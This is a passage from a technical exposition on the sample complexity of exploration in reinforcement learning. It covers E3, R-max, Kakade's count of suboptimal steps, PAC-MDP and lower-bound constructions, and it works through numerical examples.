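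2. In the estimated MDP a rare transition has probability at most α + β, so these paths contribute at most (α + β)SH there. The difference between the two contributions is at most (α + 2β)SH.
3. On all other paths, each transition has a true probability above β, so its estimate is off by a factor of at most 1 ± α/β. Over H steps the path's probability is off by at most (1 ± α/β)ᴴ.
4. A higher threshold makes step 2 worse and step 3 better. Kearns and Singh choose β = √α, so that the relative error in step 3 is also √α.

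With √α = ε/(12SH), the rare paths account for an error of at most 3√α·SH = ε/4. For the others, the factor (1 + √α)ᴴ is at most 1 + 2H√α, which adds no more than ε/(6S). The error in the rewards adds about α, which is tiny, and the total is below ε. (The published proof uses a lower bound on the factor in step 3 where it needs an upper bound, but correcting this changes only the constants.)

In the small example, α is 10⁻⁶ if we ignore the 12. Estimating a probability to within α takes on the order of 1/α² tries, just as telling two coins apart does. So a state is known after about

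m = (SH/ε)⁴ = 1,000⁴ = 10¹²

tries of each action. The fourth power comes from squaring twice, once in the choice of β and once in the coin-flipping bound.

### Explore or exploit

The explore-or-exploit lemma shows that the learner cannot get stuck among the states it knows while earning little, a possibility the simulation lemma leaves open. From any known state, either there is a nearly optimal plan that stays among the known states, or there is a plan that has a fair chance of leaving them within H steps.

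Each path of the best H-step policy in the real MDP either stays in known states throughout or leaves them at some point. The paths that stay contribute the same value in the known-state MDP as in the real one, because the two agree on known states. So if the policy's value in the known-state MDP is more than ε/2 below its real value, the paths that leave must account for at least ε/2 of the real value. Each path is worth at most 1, so the policy must leave the known states with probability at least ε/2.

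For instance, if the best policy is worth 0.6, but only 0.5 when we count nothing outside the known states, then it leaves those states at least 10% of the time. The learner doesn't know this policy, but the exploration plan maximizes the chance of leaving, so it leaves at least as often. The learner also computes this plan from estimates, which changes the constants slightly, by the simulation lemma.

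A learner with few opportunities to discover something new is therefore already acting nearly as well as possible. The argument relies on rewards having a maximum. If an unknown state could hold a reward of a million, a plan with one chance in a million of reaching it could have as much expected reward as the best plan the learner knows, and a learner that ignored it wouldn't be near-optimal.

### Counting the steps

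Every action E3 takes is either a step of balanced wandering or part of an exploration or exploitation attempt of at most H steps. A state becomes known after E3 has tried each action there m times, and E3 never wanders from a known state. If we ignore the factor A, as Kearns and Singh do, E3 therefore takes at most S·m wandering steps in total.

Each exploration attempt produces at least one wandering step with probability at least ε/2, or 5% in the example, and we need S·m wandering steps in total. Valiant's urn lemma applies here, with wandering steps in place of new kinds of marble, so on the order of S·m/ε attempts are enough. Kearns and Singh use a Chernoff bound directly and get the same result up to logarithmic factors.

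In the discounted case no further steps need counting, because the learner halts as soon as it can exploit. In the undiscounted case it must keep exploiting to make up for the reward it lost while exploring. It may have received no reward during exploration, so exploration can be at most a fraction of about ε of all its steps, which adds another factor of 1/ε.

| Quantity | Formula | S = 10, H = 10, ε = 0.1 |
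|---|---|---|
| Tries of each action until a state is known | (SH/ε)⁴ = m | 10¹² |
| Wandering steps | S·m | 10¹³ |
| Exploration attempts | S·m/ε | 10¹⁴ |
| Steps until the discounted version halts | H·S·m/ε | 10¹⁵ |
| Steps until the average reward is near-optimal | H·S·m/ε² | 10¹⁶ |

Written out, the last row is S⁵H⁵/ε⁶. Doubling the number of states multiplies the bound by 32, and halving ε multiplies it by 64. A learner taking a million steps per second would need more than 300 years to take 10¹⁶ steps, in an environment whose transition table has 200 entries. The full bound is larger still, because order notation omits the factor of 12 in the simulation lemma, which contributes 12⁴, or about 20,000.

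The proof allots δ/3 of the failure probability δ to each of three kinds of failure. The estimates at some known state may be inaccurate, too many exploration attempts may fail, or, in the undiscounted case, the exploitation attempts may yield lower returns than expected. The last hardly affects the count, because about 1/ε² = 100 exploitation attempts are enough to average out the random variation, and the learner makes far more than that anyway.

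### Which steps are wasteful

Kearns and Singh write that they made "no serious attempt to minimize these worst-case bounds", because they only wanted the simplest proof that the bounds were polynomial. They expect a practical implementation to do considerably better on natural problems. On the three-state lock, the formula gives about 6 × 10¹⁰ steps for ε = 0.1, while E3 with m = 1 needed nine. That comparison is a little unfair, since m = 1 is only safe if we know in advance that nothing is random. But in the general case, too, most of the gap comes from the proof.

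The factor m accounts for twelve of the sixteen powers of ten. It is large because the simulation lemma requires each transition probability to be accurate on its own. Kakade, who calls the E3 bounds "somewhat loose", requires only that the errors in each row of the table, summed over all possible next states, come to at most ε/H. The total difference between the two models' path probabilities then grows by at most ε/H per step, so it is at most ε after H steps. Since no path is worth more than 1, the values also differ by at most ε. Rare transitions need no separate treatment, because a large percentage error in a tiny probability adds very little to the sum.

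This weaker condition requires on the order of S·H²/ε² tries of each action, which is 100,000 instead of 10¹². A simple argument that gives every next state an equal share of the error would add another factor of S. Kakade avoids this by allowing larger errors for more likely next states, in line with how much their estimates fluctuate. Putting the new m into the table above, with the rest of the count unchanged, lowers the bound for the undiscounted case from 10¹⁶ to 10⁹.

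Adding up the errors step by step also gives a slightly loose bound, as Lobel and Parr (2024) show in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. Suppose the errors in each row of the estimated table sum to at most e, and the rewards are exact. The usual argument bounds the difference between the two distributions over states after t steps by t·e, which keeps growing even though two distributions can't differ by more than 2. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap, the probability that the two distributions share. It starts at 1, and each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − e/2 of it, so after t steps it is at least (1 − e/2)^t, which shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative.

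For γ = 0.9 and scaled values, their bound on the error in value is x/(0.1 + x) with x = 0.45e, where the usual one is x/0.1. If e = 0.4, the usual bound is 1.8, which is useless because values lie between 0 and 1, while theirs is 0.64. They also give a pair of two-state MDPs that attain the bound exactly, so nobody can improve on it without further assumptions. The improvement matters mainly when the model is crude, and it is small for learners like E3. To get the value right to within 0.1, e has to be at most 0.022 by the usual bound and 0.025 by the new one, which reduces the number of samples by about a fifth.

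The count of exploration attempts is pessimistic too. It includes only one wandering step per successful attempt, though the learner will often wander through several unknown states before it returns to a known one. It also assumes that each attempt has only the minimum 5% chance of success, though every attempt in the lock succeeded, and that the learner must get to know every state before it can exploit. It seems hard to build an MDP in which all of these worst cases occur at once.

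### Doing without the optimal value and the mixing time

The learner used the optimal value only to decide whether its exploitation plan was good enough. It can do without this value by first using its own model to calculate the exploration plan's chance of leaving the known states. If that chance is at least ε/2, the learner explores. Otherwise, the explore-or-exploit lemma implies that the exploitation plan is near-optimal, and the learner follows it.

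This requires more exploration. In the lock where the first wrong action gives a reward of 0.3, the learner that was given the optimal value stopped exploring after four steps. The new learner calculates that it can leave state 1 with certainty, so it keeps exploring until all three states are known. In general, it explores every state it can reach with reasonable probability before it exploits.

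As a practical compromise, Kearns and Singh suggest that the learner exploit most of the time and follow the exploration plan with a probability that declines over time. This resembles ε-greedy exploration, except that the learner follows a whole plan for reaching an unknown state instead of taking one random action. They give a probability of 1/t at step t as an example and expect it to keep the time polynomial. That seems too optimistic, since such a learner makes on average fewer than 30 exploration attempts in its first 10¹² steps, and the worst case requires 10¹⁴ attempts. A probability of 1/√t would produce attempts at a polynomial rate, but the number of steps would grow as the square of the number of attempts.

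The mixing time T is also an input, but it usually can't be known in advance. The solution is to run the algorithm with T = 1, then T = 2, and so on. All the runs up to T together take at most T times as long as the last one, so the total time is still polynomial. The time for a run grows like T⁵, so the runs from 1 to 10 take only 2.2 times as long as the run with T = 10. The learner then has to continue for long enough to outweigh the low rewards of the early runs. For an implementation, Kearns and Singh recommend sharing the partial models among the runs, because otherwise each run discards the data from the previous ones.

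Later work has examined in much more depth how this kind of ignorance affects sample complexity, often using other measures of how slow an MDP is. One is the diameter D, the expected number of steps the quickest policy takes to travel between the two states that are farthest apart. With a simulator and no prior knowledge of D, the algorithm in *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) needs on the order of SAD/ε² + S²AD² samples. For the small example with D = 10, that makes 40,000. When ε is small, the first term dominates and matches the lower bound for the problem, so not knowing D adds almost nothing to the number of samples needed.

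*Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) shows that a learner with a single stream of experience can have more regret if it doesn't know the span, which is how much more total reward it gains in the long run by starting in the best state instead of the worst. If S and A are small constants, a learner that knows the span has start-up regret on the order of the span. Any learner that doesn't know the span, but whose regret is still the best possible over long runs, must have start-up regret on the order of the span squared on some MDPs. With a span of 1,000, this is about a million instead of a thousand.

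Some dependence on the mixing time is unavoidable. The two-state example proves this for a learner with a stream of experience, because the learner has to wait in state 0. The proof fails with a simulator, since the learner can query state 1 directly. But Jin and Sidford (2021) prove in *Towards Tight Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Average-reward MDPs* that, for algorithms that fix their queries in advance, the number of samples must grow at least linearly with the mixing time in the worst case.

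### What Kearns and Singh left open

The learner in E3 observes its exact state and keeps a separate record for every state. Kearns and Singh list both as limitations. A robot with a blurry camera violates the first, and a bound polynomial in the number of states S is useless when an MDP has more states than the learner could ever visit. By then, Kearns had already worked with Daphne Koller on a version for factored MDPs, whose states consist of many separate variables. In 2003, Kakade, Kearns and Langford showed that exploration is also possible with infinitely many states, given a notion of distance between them.

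Kearns and Singh also wanted an algorithm that keeps no model, only a policy or perhaps several. E3 stores S²A estimated probabilities, and it was unclear whether a learner needed to get all of them right to act well. Strehl and colleagues answered this in 2006 with a model-free algorithm.

Kearns and Singh thought the bounds "far too large to immediately claim the practical relevance" of the algorithm, but they found its ideas promising and were working on an implementation. R-max, which Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2001, combines E3's two plans into one by assuming that unknown states give the highest possible reward. The algorithm in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (2026) still explores separately. It keeps a set of known transitions, and when its planned policy first reaches a state-action pair it hasn't learned, it switches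 to an exploration routine for the rest of the episode. A pair counts as learned after 10,000·log(1/δ) successful calls to this routine, or about 30,000 for δ = 0.05.

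## Kakade's count of suboptimal steps and the R-max algorithm

E3 needs one plan for exploring and another for collecting reward because its partial model gives unknown states no reward. A learner that only maximized reward in that model would have no reason to visit them. *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) instead assumes that any action it hasn't tried often enough in a state gives the highest possible reward, so a single plan can both explore and collect reward.

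### One plan instead of two

R-max (the name refers to the maximal reward) starts with a model in which every action in every state gives a reward of 1 and leads to an extra state, where the learner stays forever and receives 1 on every step. It computes the best plan for the next H steps by value iteration, follows it, and records where each action leads. Once it has tried an action in a state m times, it replaces the initial entry in the model with the frequencies it has observed, and plans again. It needs no separate rule for exploring, because the model assigns a high value to actions tried fewer than m times, and the learner always follows the plan with the highest value.

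On the three-state lock from the previous section, R-max with m = 1 takes the same nine steps as E3. The two learners differ when a wrong action gives a reward. Suppose the wrong action in state 1 gives 0.3. An E3 learner that knows the optimal value settles for this after step 4. R-max compares the 0.9 it would get from three wrong moves with 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 for moving right into state 2, which is still unknown, so it explores. After step 6 it also knows state 2, and it compares 0.9 with 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 for going on to state 3, so it goes on and opens the lock.

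If the wrong action gives 0.4 instead, R-max stops trying to open the lock after step 6. Three wrong moves now earn 1.2, while its optimistic estimate of the reward from state 3 is 1. It never finds the reward there, but it loses nothing, since opening the lock yields only 1 every three steps. An E3 learner that doesn't know the optimal value would explore state 3 anyway.

Researchers had used optimism of this kind for years without a proof that it works. Brafman and Tennenholtz mention a survey that lists it under "Ad-Hoc Techniques" and a textbook that describes it as a simple trick.

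They also wanted to avoid E3's explicit choice between exploring and exploiting because they were designing a learner for two-player games, in which the opponent's move also affects the next state. If such a learner follows a plan that only aims to leave the known states, the opponent may be able to keep it there, and then the learner gets neither information nor reward. R-max instead picks the plan with the highest value it can guarantee against any opponent. If the opponent keeps the learner among known states, where the model is accurate, the learner receives about as much reward as it planned for. An MDP is the special case in which the opponent has only one possible move.

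R-max requires the highest possible reward as an input. Overestimating it is safe but wastes steps, because the learner then pursues unknown states that it has little chance of reaching. Brafman and Tennenholtz suggest starting with a guess and raising it whenever a reward is as large as the guess, but say that this needs a more rigorous justification.

### The original guarantee

Brafman and Tennenholtz prove nearly the same result for R-max that Kearns and Singh prove for E3. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's average reward comes within 2ε of the best that any policy with an ε-return mixing time of at most T can achieve, after a number of steps polynomial in S, A, T, 1/ε and 1/δ. They score each policy by its worst starting state, as Kearns and Singh do in E3's general theorem.

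If T is unknown, the learner again tries T = 1, T = 2 and so on. Like E3, it never stops raising T, so after an extremely long run it plans over horizons exponentially longer than it needs, and the planning takes exponential time. Brafman and Tennenholtz don't consider this serious, since the learner behaves near-optimally for the exponentially long period before it happens.

R-max needs fewer tries per action than E3 because of a tighter simulation lemma. The proof switches from the true model to the estimated one a step at a time, rather than comparing the probabilities of whole paths. First only step 1 uses the estimated transitions, then steps 1 and 2, and so on up to H. Each switch changes a single transition with S possible outcomes, so if every estimated probability is within α of the truth, the value changes by at most S·α. The total change after H switches is at most S·H·α, so α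 = ε/(SH) keeps it within ε.

In the small example, α is now 0.001, compared with 10⁻⁶ for E3. An accuracy of 0.001 takes on the order of 1/α² tries, or a million. Brafman and Tennenholtz use a more convenient form of the Chernoff bound that requires 1/α³ tries, or a billion.

| Proof | What must be accurate | Tries of each action |
|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Singh | each probability, to within 10⁻⁶ | 10¹² |
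| Brafman and Tennenholtz | each probability, to within 10⁻³ | 10⁹ as published, 10⁶ with a tighter calculation |
| Kakade | the errors in each row of the table, to a sum of 10⁻² | 10⁵ |

### How many steps does the learner get wrong?

Both guarantees are about reward averaged over a long run, so the number of steps includes the time a learner needs to make up for reward it lost while exploring. Kakade used a more direct measure, the number of steps on which the learner does badly.

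To make this precise, he treats the whole learner, memory included, as one rule that turns everything it has seen so far into a next action. At any time t, this rule has a value. It is the expected scaled reward the learner will collect from its current state on, given its history, and it takes into account any exploring the learner has yet to do. Step t counts as suboptimal if

V^A(history up to t) < V*(s_t) − ε,

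where A is the learner, s_t is the state it is in, and V* is the best possible value from that state. The sample complexity of exploration is the number of steps for which this holds.

The definition depends on the learner's future behavior, so it doesn't simply count exploratory actions. Suppose γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1, and the learner could earn 1 on every step. If it earns nothing now and acts optimally afterwards, its value is 0.9, which is just within ε of the optimum, so the step doesn't count. If it acts optimally now but earns nothing on the next five steps before acting optimally again, its value is only 0.63, and the present step counts even though its action is optimal.

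For undiscounted rewards, Kakade divides the run into cycles of H steps and judges the learner by the reward it can still collect before the current cycle ends. The cycles are necessary because the best H-step plan depends on how many steps remain. For instance, climbing toward a reward is pointless if too few steps remain to reach it.

Kakade also considered a more ambitious goal, in which a learner that knew how likely each possible MDP was would maximize its expected total reward over the entire run. Every action would then serve that goal, so there would be no separate exploration to count. An efficient method exists for environments with a single state, but the computation is generally intractable for several states. Exploration is distinct from exploitation only when the learner plans over a horizon H shorter than its run, because some steps are then suboptimal over H even though they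 help later.

Kakade's count of suboptimal steps covers every state the learner visits and doesn't require mixing times or a halting rule. Its upper bound doesn't depend on the length of the run. If the bound is 200 million steps, the learner acts near-optimally on at least 98% of the steps in a run of 10 billion.

### Why an optimistic plan either explores or earns

Kakade proves his upper bound for a slightly modified R-max. This version uses E3's known states and balanced wandering, and it computes a new plan only when another state becomes known. In the small example, the learner therefore computes at most 10 plans, which take about 20,000 multiplications in total, and otherwise looks up the next action.

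The main step is a lemma about an imaginary MDP, M_K. Its known states work exactly as in the real MDP M, while an unknown state pays 1 on every step and has no exit. Let P(π) be the probability that a policy π, followed for H steps in the real MDP, leaves the known states. Then for every π,

V_M(π) ≤ V_{M_K}(π), and V_M(π) ≥ V_{M_K}(π) − P(π).

This follows from comparing the two MDPs path by path. A path that stays among the known states has the same probability and the same reward in both. A path that leaves them earns 1 on every remaining step in M_K, which is at least as much as it can earn in M, and this gives the first inequality. The second inequality holds because the paths that leave have total probability P(π) and no path has a value above 1, so the two values can't differ by more than P(π).

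Now let π̂ be the best policy in M_K, which is the one an R-max learner with perfect estimates would follow, and let π* be the best policy in the real MDP. Using the second inequality, then the fact that π̂ is the best in M_K, and then the first inequality,

V_M(π̂) ≥ V_{M_K}(π̂) − P(π̂) ≥ V_{M_K}(π*) − P(π̂) ≥ V_M(π*) − P(π̂).

So the learner's value falls short of the optimum by at most its chance of reaching an unknown state. If that chance is 3%, its value is within 0.03 of the best possible. This holds even though the learner drops its plan and starts wandering once it reaches an unknown state, because the proof counts any reward after that point as zero.

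The explore-or-exploit lemma for E3 showed only that some plan had a fair chance of leaving the known states, and the learner had to find that plan and switch to it. The lemma here is about the plan the learner is already following. Kakade notes that this makes the stronger guarantee possible, because the expected value of a learner that switches between two policies isn't directly tied to either policy. He conjectures that a straightforward version of E3 would have a larger bound in terms of H and 1/ε.

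A real learner plans with estimates, so its plan may not be the best one in M_K. If the estimates are good enough that the plan loses at most ε there, the learner's value is at least V* − ε − P(π̂). So either the learner is within 2ε of optimal, or it has a chance above ε of reaching an unknown state in the current cycle. We can therefore bound how often the learner does badly by bounding how often it explores.

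### How many tries make a state known

As in the previous section, the errors in each row of the estimated transition table must sum to at most ε/H, which is 0.01 in the small example.

The number of tries this takes follows from how far an estimate typically strays. If a next state has probability p, its observed frequency after m tries is typically off by about √(p/m). Summed over S next states, these errors are largest when all the probabilities are equal, and even then they come to only about √(S/m). This is at most ε/H when

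m = S·H²/ε² = 100,000.

With ten equally likely next states and 100,000 tries, each frequency is typically off by about 0.00095, so the ten errors add up to roughly 0.0095, just below the limit.

The learner needs slightly more samples to be confident about every row at once. Strehl and colleagues use a bound that keeps the row error to at most √(2·[ln(2ˢ − 2) + ln(1/δ′)]/m) with probability at least 1 − δ′. If we split a 5% failure probability evenly among the 20 state-action pairs, δ′ is 0.0025 and m is about 260,000.

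Bounds like this assume independent draws, but it isn't obvious that a learner's data are independent, because the result of one try can determine whether there will be another. *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008) gives an example with three states and one action. State 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 leads to state 1 or state 3 with equal probability, and state 3 has no exit. A learner that has visited state 2 ten times must have returned to state 1 after each of the first nine visits. It therefore estimates the chance of returning at 90% or 100%, although the true chance is 50%.

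But the learner has only a 1 in 512 chance of reaching state 2 ten times. Strehl and Littman prove that, in general, a learner is no more likely to see any particular sequence of m outcomes than someone who draws m outcomes independently. Misleading sequences are therefore no more common in a learner's data than in independent samples, so the usual bounds apply.

### Adding up the suboptimal steps

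An unknown state becomes known after A·m visits, so the learner can reach unknown states at most S·A·m times. The H steps that follow a suboptimal step count as one attempt to explore, which succeeds if the learner reaches an unknown state. Each attempt succeeds with probability at least ε, whatever happened before. By the reasoning in Valiant's urn lemma, on the order of S·A·m/ε attempts are enough to make all the unknown states known, and each attempt covers at most H suboptimal steps.

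| Quantity | Formula | S = 10, A = 2, H = 10, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tries of each action until a state is known | S·H²/ε² = m | 10⁵ |
| Successful explorations | S·A·m | 2 × 10⁶ |
| Attempts | S·A·m/ε | 2 × 10⁷ |
| Suboptimal steps | H·S·A·m/ε = S²A·H³/ε³ | 2 × 10⁸ |

Strehl and colleagues bound the number of suboptimal steps R-max takes by S²A·H⁶/ε³ with unscaled values. Replacing ε by εH gives S²A·H³/ε³, which agrees with Kakade's bound.

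Constants make the number larger. The proof gives 2ε instead of ε, so we must use ε/2 throughout, and each action then needs about a million tries. With the urn lemma's formula for the number of attempts, the total is about 8 billion steps. A learner that takes a million steps per second would finish in a little over two hours, compared with more than 300 years for the E3 bound, which left out even more constants.

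Nearly all of this improvement comes from the smaller m. With the same m, the previous section's count for E3 was 10⁹ steps. The factor A doubles the count for R-max, but the count avoids a factor of 1/ε = 10 because the learner doesn't have to keep going until later rewards outweigh its early losses.

The factor S²A in the formula is the number of entries in the transition table, and Kakade finds it intuitive that the learner should take suboptimal steps to learn each one. But his lower bound grows only with S·A, so the learner may not need an accurate table at all. Two of the three factors of 1/ε come from the accuracy of the estimates, as with the coins. The third arises because an attempt to explore may succeed only a fraction ε of the time.

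If the MDP is deterministic, one try of each action in each state is enough and every attempt succeeds. The bound then shrinks to S·A·H, which in the example is 200 steps, a million times fewer than with randomness.

In experiments, a good threshold was far below 100,000. Strehl and Littman ran R-max on two small problems with γ = 0.95 and searched for the value of m that earned the most reward in 5,000 steps. The first, RiverSwim, has six states in a row. Swimming upstream usually fails to move the learner forward, but the reward at the far end is 10,000, while drifting back to the start gives a reward of 5. The best m was 16, whereas the formula with ε = 0.1 gives 240,000.

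In the second problem, SixArms, the learner chooses among six levers that open different rooms with different probabilities, and the rooms that open more rarely give larger rewards. R-max did best with m = 6 but did not do well with any setting. With a low m it often settled on an inferior lever, and with a high m it wasted many tries on clearly inferior levers. The cause is the fixed threshold, because R-max plans as if it had learned nothing about an action until the m-th try. Strehl and Littman's algorithm reduces its optimism a little with every try, and it quickly ruled out the bad levers.

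### PAC-MDP

Kakade's definition became a standard one. Strehl and colleagues use it to define PAC-MDP (probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes) algorithms. An algorithm is PAC-MDP if, for any ε and δ, its sample complexity of exploration is at most polynomial in S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ and H with probability at least 1 − δ. They call it efficient if its memory and its computation per step are also polynomial. R-max is an efficient PAC-MDP algorithm.

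They also reduce Kakade's proof to three conditions that are enough for any learner that always takes the action with the highest estimated value. The learner's estimates must never be much below the true optimal values. They must also be close to what its policy would earn if everything unknown were as good as the learner supposes. Finally, the total number of times the learner changes an estimate or encounters something unknown must be bounded.

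A PAC learner in Valiant's sense makes its mistakes during training and then outputs a rule, whereas a PAC-MDP learner may make mistakes at any time and need not know when it has made its last one. Strehl and Littman argue that this difference is necessary. If a door in a building opens, on average, once in a billion steps, any learner that finally gets through it will make mistakes in the rooms behind it, so no learner could meet a deadline for its last mistake. The closest counterpart in supervised learning is Littlestone's mistake-bound model, which bounds the total number of errors a learner makes as it predicts one example after another.

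In reinforcement learning, "PAC" alone now often means something different from "PAC-MDP". Jamieson, in slides for a university course on the statistics of reinforcement learning, defines a PAC algorithm as one that outputs a near-optimal policy after K episodes, with probability at least 1 − δ. This is close to Fiechter's definition, and Jamieson points out that it doesn't account for the reward lost by playing bad policies during training. The PAC-MDP criterion does count suboptimal steps during learning, but it counts each one equally, however suboptimal it is.

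### What a bare count leaves out

The count can be criticized for treating all suboptimal steps alike. With ε = 0.1, a step on which the learner's value is 0.11 below optimal adds one to the count, and so does a step on which the learner could have obtained the maximum value but will get nothing. The count also doesn't limit when the suboptimal steps occur, so a learner could earn nothing for its first 200 million steps and still satisfy the bound. *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) criticizes this on practical grounds, arguing that theorists had mostly studied near-optimal behavior after a long period of exploration, whereas users need satisfactory behavior soon. The paper therefore proposes requirements that are weaker than PAC-MDP and that a learner can meet earlier.

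Losses of up to ε never count, however many there are. Over 10 billion steps, a learner that is always 0.1 below the optimum loses about a billion units of reward. That is five times the most a learner could lose on 200 million suboptimal steps.

Strehl and Littman answered part of this criticism in 2005 with a measure they call average loss, and proved the result again in more detail in 2008. At each step, they take the best possible value from the learner's current state and subtract the discounted reward the learner actually receives from then until the run ends. The average loss is the average of these differences over the run. It uses actual rewards instead of expected ones, and a severe mistake adds more to it than a slight one.

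They show that a learner with low sample complexity of exploration also has low average loss if the run is long enough. The argument splits the loss into parts, and the values here are scaled.

1. Actual rewards differ from expected ones because of luck. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 60,000 steps are enough to bring the average effect of luck below ε.
2. On the steps that don't count as suboptimal, the learner's expected loss is at most ε by definition.
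3. Each suboptimal step costs at most 1, because values lie between 0 and 1. If there are at most C of them, they add at most C/T to the average over T steps, which is below ε once T exceeds C/ε.
4. The run ends at some point, which cuts off the rewards of the last few steps. In a long run this adds less than another ε.

The average loss is therefore at most 4ε with high probability. For the small example, C is 2 × 10⁸, so a run of 2 billion steps has an average loss of at most 0.4. To bring this bound down to 0.1, we have to set ε to 0.025, which multiplies C by 64 and lengthens the run to about 5 × 10¹¹ steps.

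The count treats all suboptimal steps alike, but over a long run the average loss per step would be small even if each of them incurred the largest possible loss. The result does not rule out that the losses are all concentrated early in the run.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The count has a more serious weakness, because it compares the learner with the best it could do from its current state. For example, a robot on a ledge might earn a reward of 0.8 on every step it stays put, while its other action sends it into a pit that it can never leave and where it earns nothing. If the robot knows neither fact and runs R-max with balanced wandering, it tries both actions in turn and falls in on the first or second step.

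At most two steps count as suboptimal. Once the robot is in the pit, the best possible value is 0 and the robot gets 0, so every later step counts as optimal. Over a million steps it earns at most 0.8, while a robot that never explored would earn 800,000.

It makes sense to excuse the learner, because no algorithm could satisfy a definition that counted the fall against it. Swapping the two actions gives a second ledge, on which the safe action is deadly and the deadly one is safe. A learner without prior knowledge can't tell the two ledges apart before its first move, so whatever it does first, it falls on at least one of them with probability at least one half. Strehl and Littman describe a similar case, in which the first action sends the learner to one of two separate regions, one rich and one poor, and say that it would be unfair to penalize a learner for an arbitrary first choice.

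Brafman and Tennenholtz reason similarly that a learner can find the best action in a state only if it can return often enough to compare all the actions. Near-optimal behavior is therefore possible only in states it can visit many times. Although their theorem covers every MDP, they believe it is mainly of interest where the learner can get from any state to any other.

The objection is much weaker in that kind of MDP because the learner can climb out of every pit. A mistake leads to a detour, and the count registers the mistake if the detour is short compared with the horizon. If climbing out takes much longer than H steps, even a good discounted planner may stay in the pit, and the time it spends there again counts as near-optimal.

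Average loss doesn't help with the pit, because it too is measured from the state the learner is in. The robot's losses on its first two steps add up to about 1.5, and every later step adds zero. Over a million steps its average loss is less than two millionths, although it has missed out on an average of 0.8 in reward per step.

Ignorance excuses a learner's harmful mistakes only if the learner really had no prior knowledge. Someone who builds a robot usually knows that falling is bad, but a PAC-MDP guarantee does not take into account whether the learner uses such knowledge. Ignorance is also a poor reason to be relaxed about R-max, which assumes that untried actions give the maximum reward. It will sooner or later try almost anything that could conceivably lead to a high reward, including stepping off a ledge.

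The builder's knowledge can be built into R-max. In the version that Strehl and colleagues analyze, each state-action pair starts with its own upper limit on value instead of the general maximum of 1. If the builder can guarantee that stepping off the ledge is worth at most 0.1, the learner never does it, because its estimate for staying put is higher from the start and stays higher.

Such limits also lower the bound, because its factor S·A becomes the number of pairs whose initial limit is not clearly below the best value available in their state. If prior knowledge rules out 15 of the 20 pairs in the small example, the bound falls from 200 million steps to 50 million. But every limit has to be correct. If the builder sets the limit for a good action too low, the learner may never try that action and so never discover that the limit was wrong.

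## Lower bounds on exploration

The bound for R-max allows about 200 million suboptimal steps in the small example, but R-max may take far fewer, and some other algorithm may take fewer still. A lower bound limits how much better any algorithm can do.

### Problems that look alike

A lower bound must cover every algorithm, so the proofs use a family of MDPs that are nearly identical but have different best actions. To do well on the whole family, a learner must collect enough data to work out which member it is in. A single MDP wouldn't be enough, because no MDP is hard for every algorithm. For any combination lock, for example, some algorithm enters the right combination on its first try.

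The coin from the first section shows how the argument covers every possible rule. Suppose the coin is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time, and we want a rule that looks at 25 flips and recognizes a fair coin at least 95% of the time. A sequence with k heads is 1.2ᵏ × 0.8²⁵⁻ᵏ times as likely with the biased coin as with the fair one. For sequences with nine or more heads, this ratio is at least 0.145, and a fair coin produces such sequences 94.6% of the time. So when the coin is fair, the rule must see such a sequence and answer "fair" at least 89.6% of the time. When the coin is biased, the rule therefore wrongly answers "fair" at least 0.145 × 0.896 ≈ 13% of the time. No rule can be 95% reliable about both coins after 25 flips.

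*A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025) applies this comparison of likelihoods to MDPs with a finite horizon. With few samples, a learner that is likely to make a certain choice in one MDP will also make it fairly often in a neighbouring MDP, where it is a mistake. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) uses the same kind of construction for risk-sensitive learners. It adds up the number of samples needed for each state-action pair, since samples from one pair provide no information about the others.

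### One hidden action per state

Kakade starts with two states. In the good state, the learner receives a reward of 1 at every step and never leaves. In the bad state, it receives no reward, and all actions but one keep it there. The remaining action, which Kakade picks at random, moves the learner to the good state with probability proportional to ε/H. Otherwise, the learner stays in the bad state.

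Let this probability be 4ε/H, which is 0.04 in the small example, where γ = 0.9. Always taking the hidden action is then worth 0.26, never taking it is worth 0, and choosing at random between two actions is worth 0.15, which is more than 0.1 below the best. So until the learner finds the hidden action, its steps in the bad state count as suboptimal unless it happens to be repeating that action.

A failed try of the hidden action looks just like a try of any other action. A learner that gives up on an action after 25 failures has a 36% chance of giving up on the right one. To reduce this to 5%, it has to allow 74 failures. In general, it needs on the order of (H/ε)·ln(1/δ) tries of each action.

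The problem is hardest when the hidden transition has probability ε/H. If the transition were ten times rarer, taking the action would be worth only 0.035, and the learner could ignore it and still be within ε of the optimum. If it were ten times more common, the learner would find it about ten times sooner.

To extend this to S states, Kakade gives every state except the good one its own hidden action, which leads to the good state. The good state now sends the learner back to a random one of the others with a small probability on each step. Over a long enough run the learner visits all of them, and it has to search each one separately. The total is on the order of

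S·A·H/ε

suboptimal steps, or 2,000 in the small example. The learner never has to travel to try an action again, because a failed try leaves it where it was. A simulator would save it nothing, and Kakade proves the same bound for learners that have one.

### Chains of locks

When nothing is random, the learner spends its exploration steps travelling between states. For this case Kakade requires the learner to be exactly optimal, so neither ε nor δ appears in the bound.

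The construction uses combination locks with H states each. Someone who knows the learner's algorithm can label the actions so that the right one in each state is the last one it tries. With ten states and two actions, the wrong tries take 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 steps. With A actions they take A − 1 times as many, so for a lock with H states the total is on the order of A·H². A longer lock wouldn't raise the bound, because the reward would be more than H steps from the start, and a learner at the start would lose nothing by missing it.

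For larger S, Kakade chains S/H locks together, with the last state of each leading to the start of the next. The learner has to open all of them, which takes on the order of (S/H) × A·H² = S·A·H steps. This matches the upper bound for R-max with m = 1, so in deterministic MDPs S·A·H suboptimal steps are necessary and sufficient, up to a constant factor. Kakade notes that Sven Koenig and Reid Simmons obtained related results in 1993.

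Both constructions produce a factor of H. The factor arises in the locks because the learner has to walk back after each mistake, and in the random MDP because it has to wait for a rare event.

### From a rare event to a biased coin

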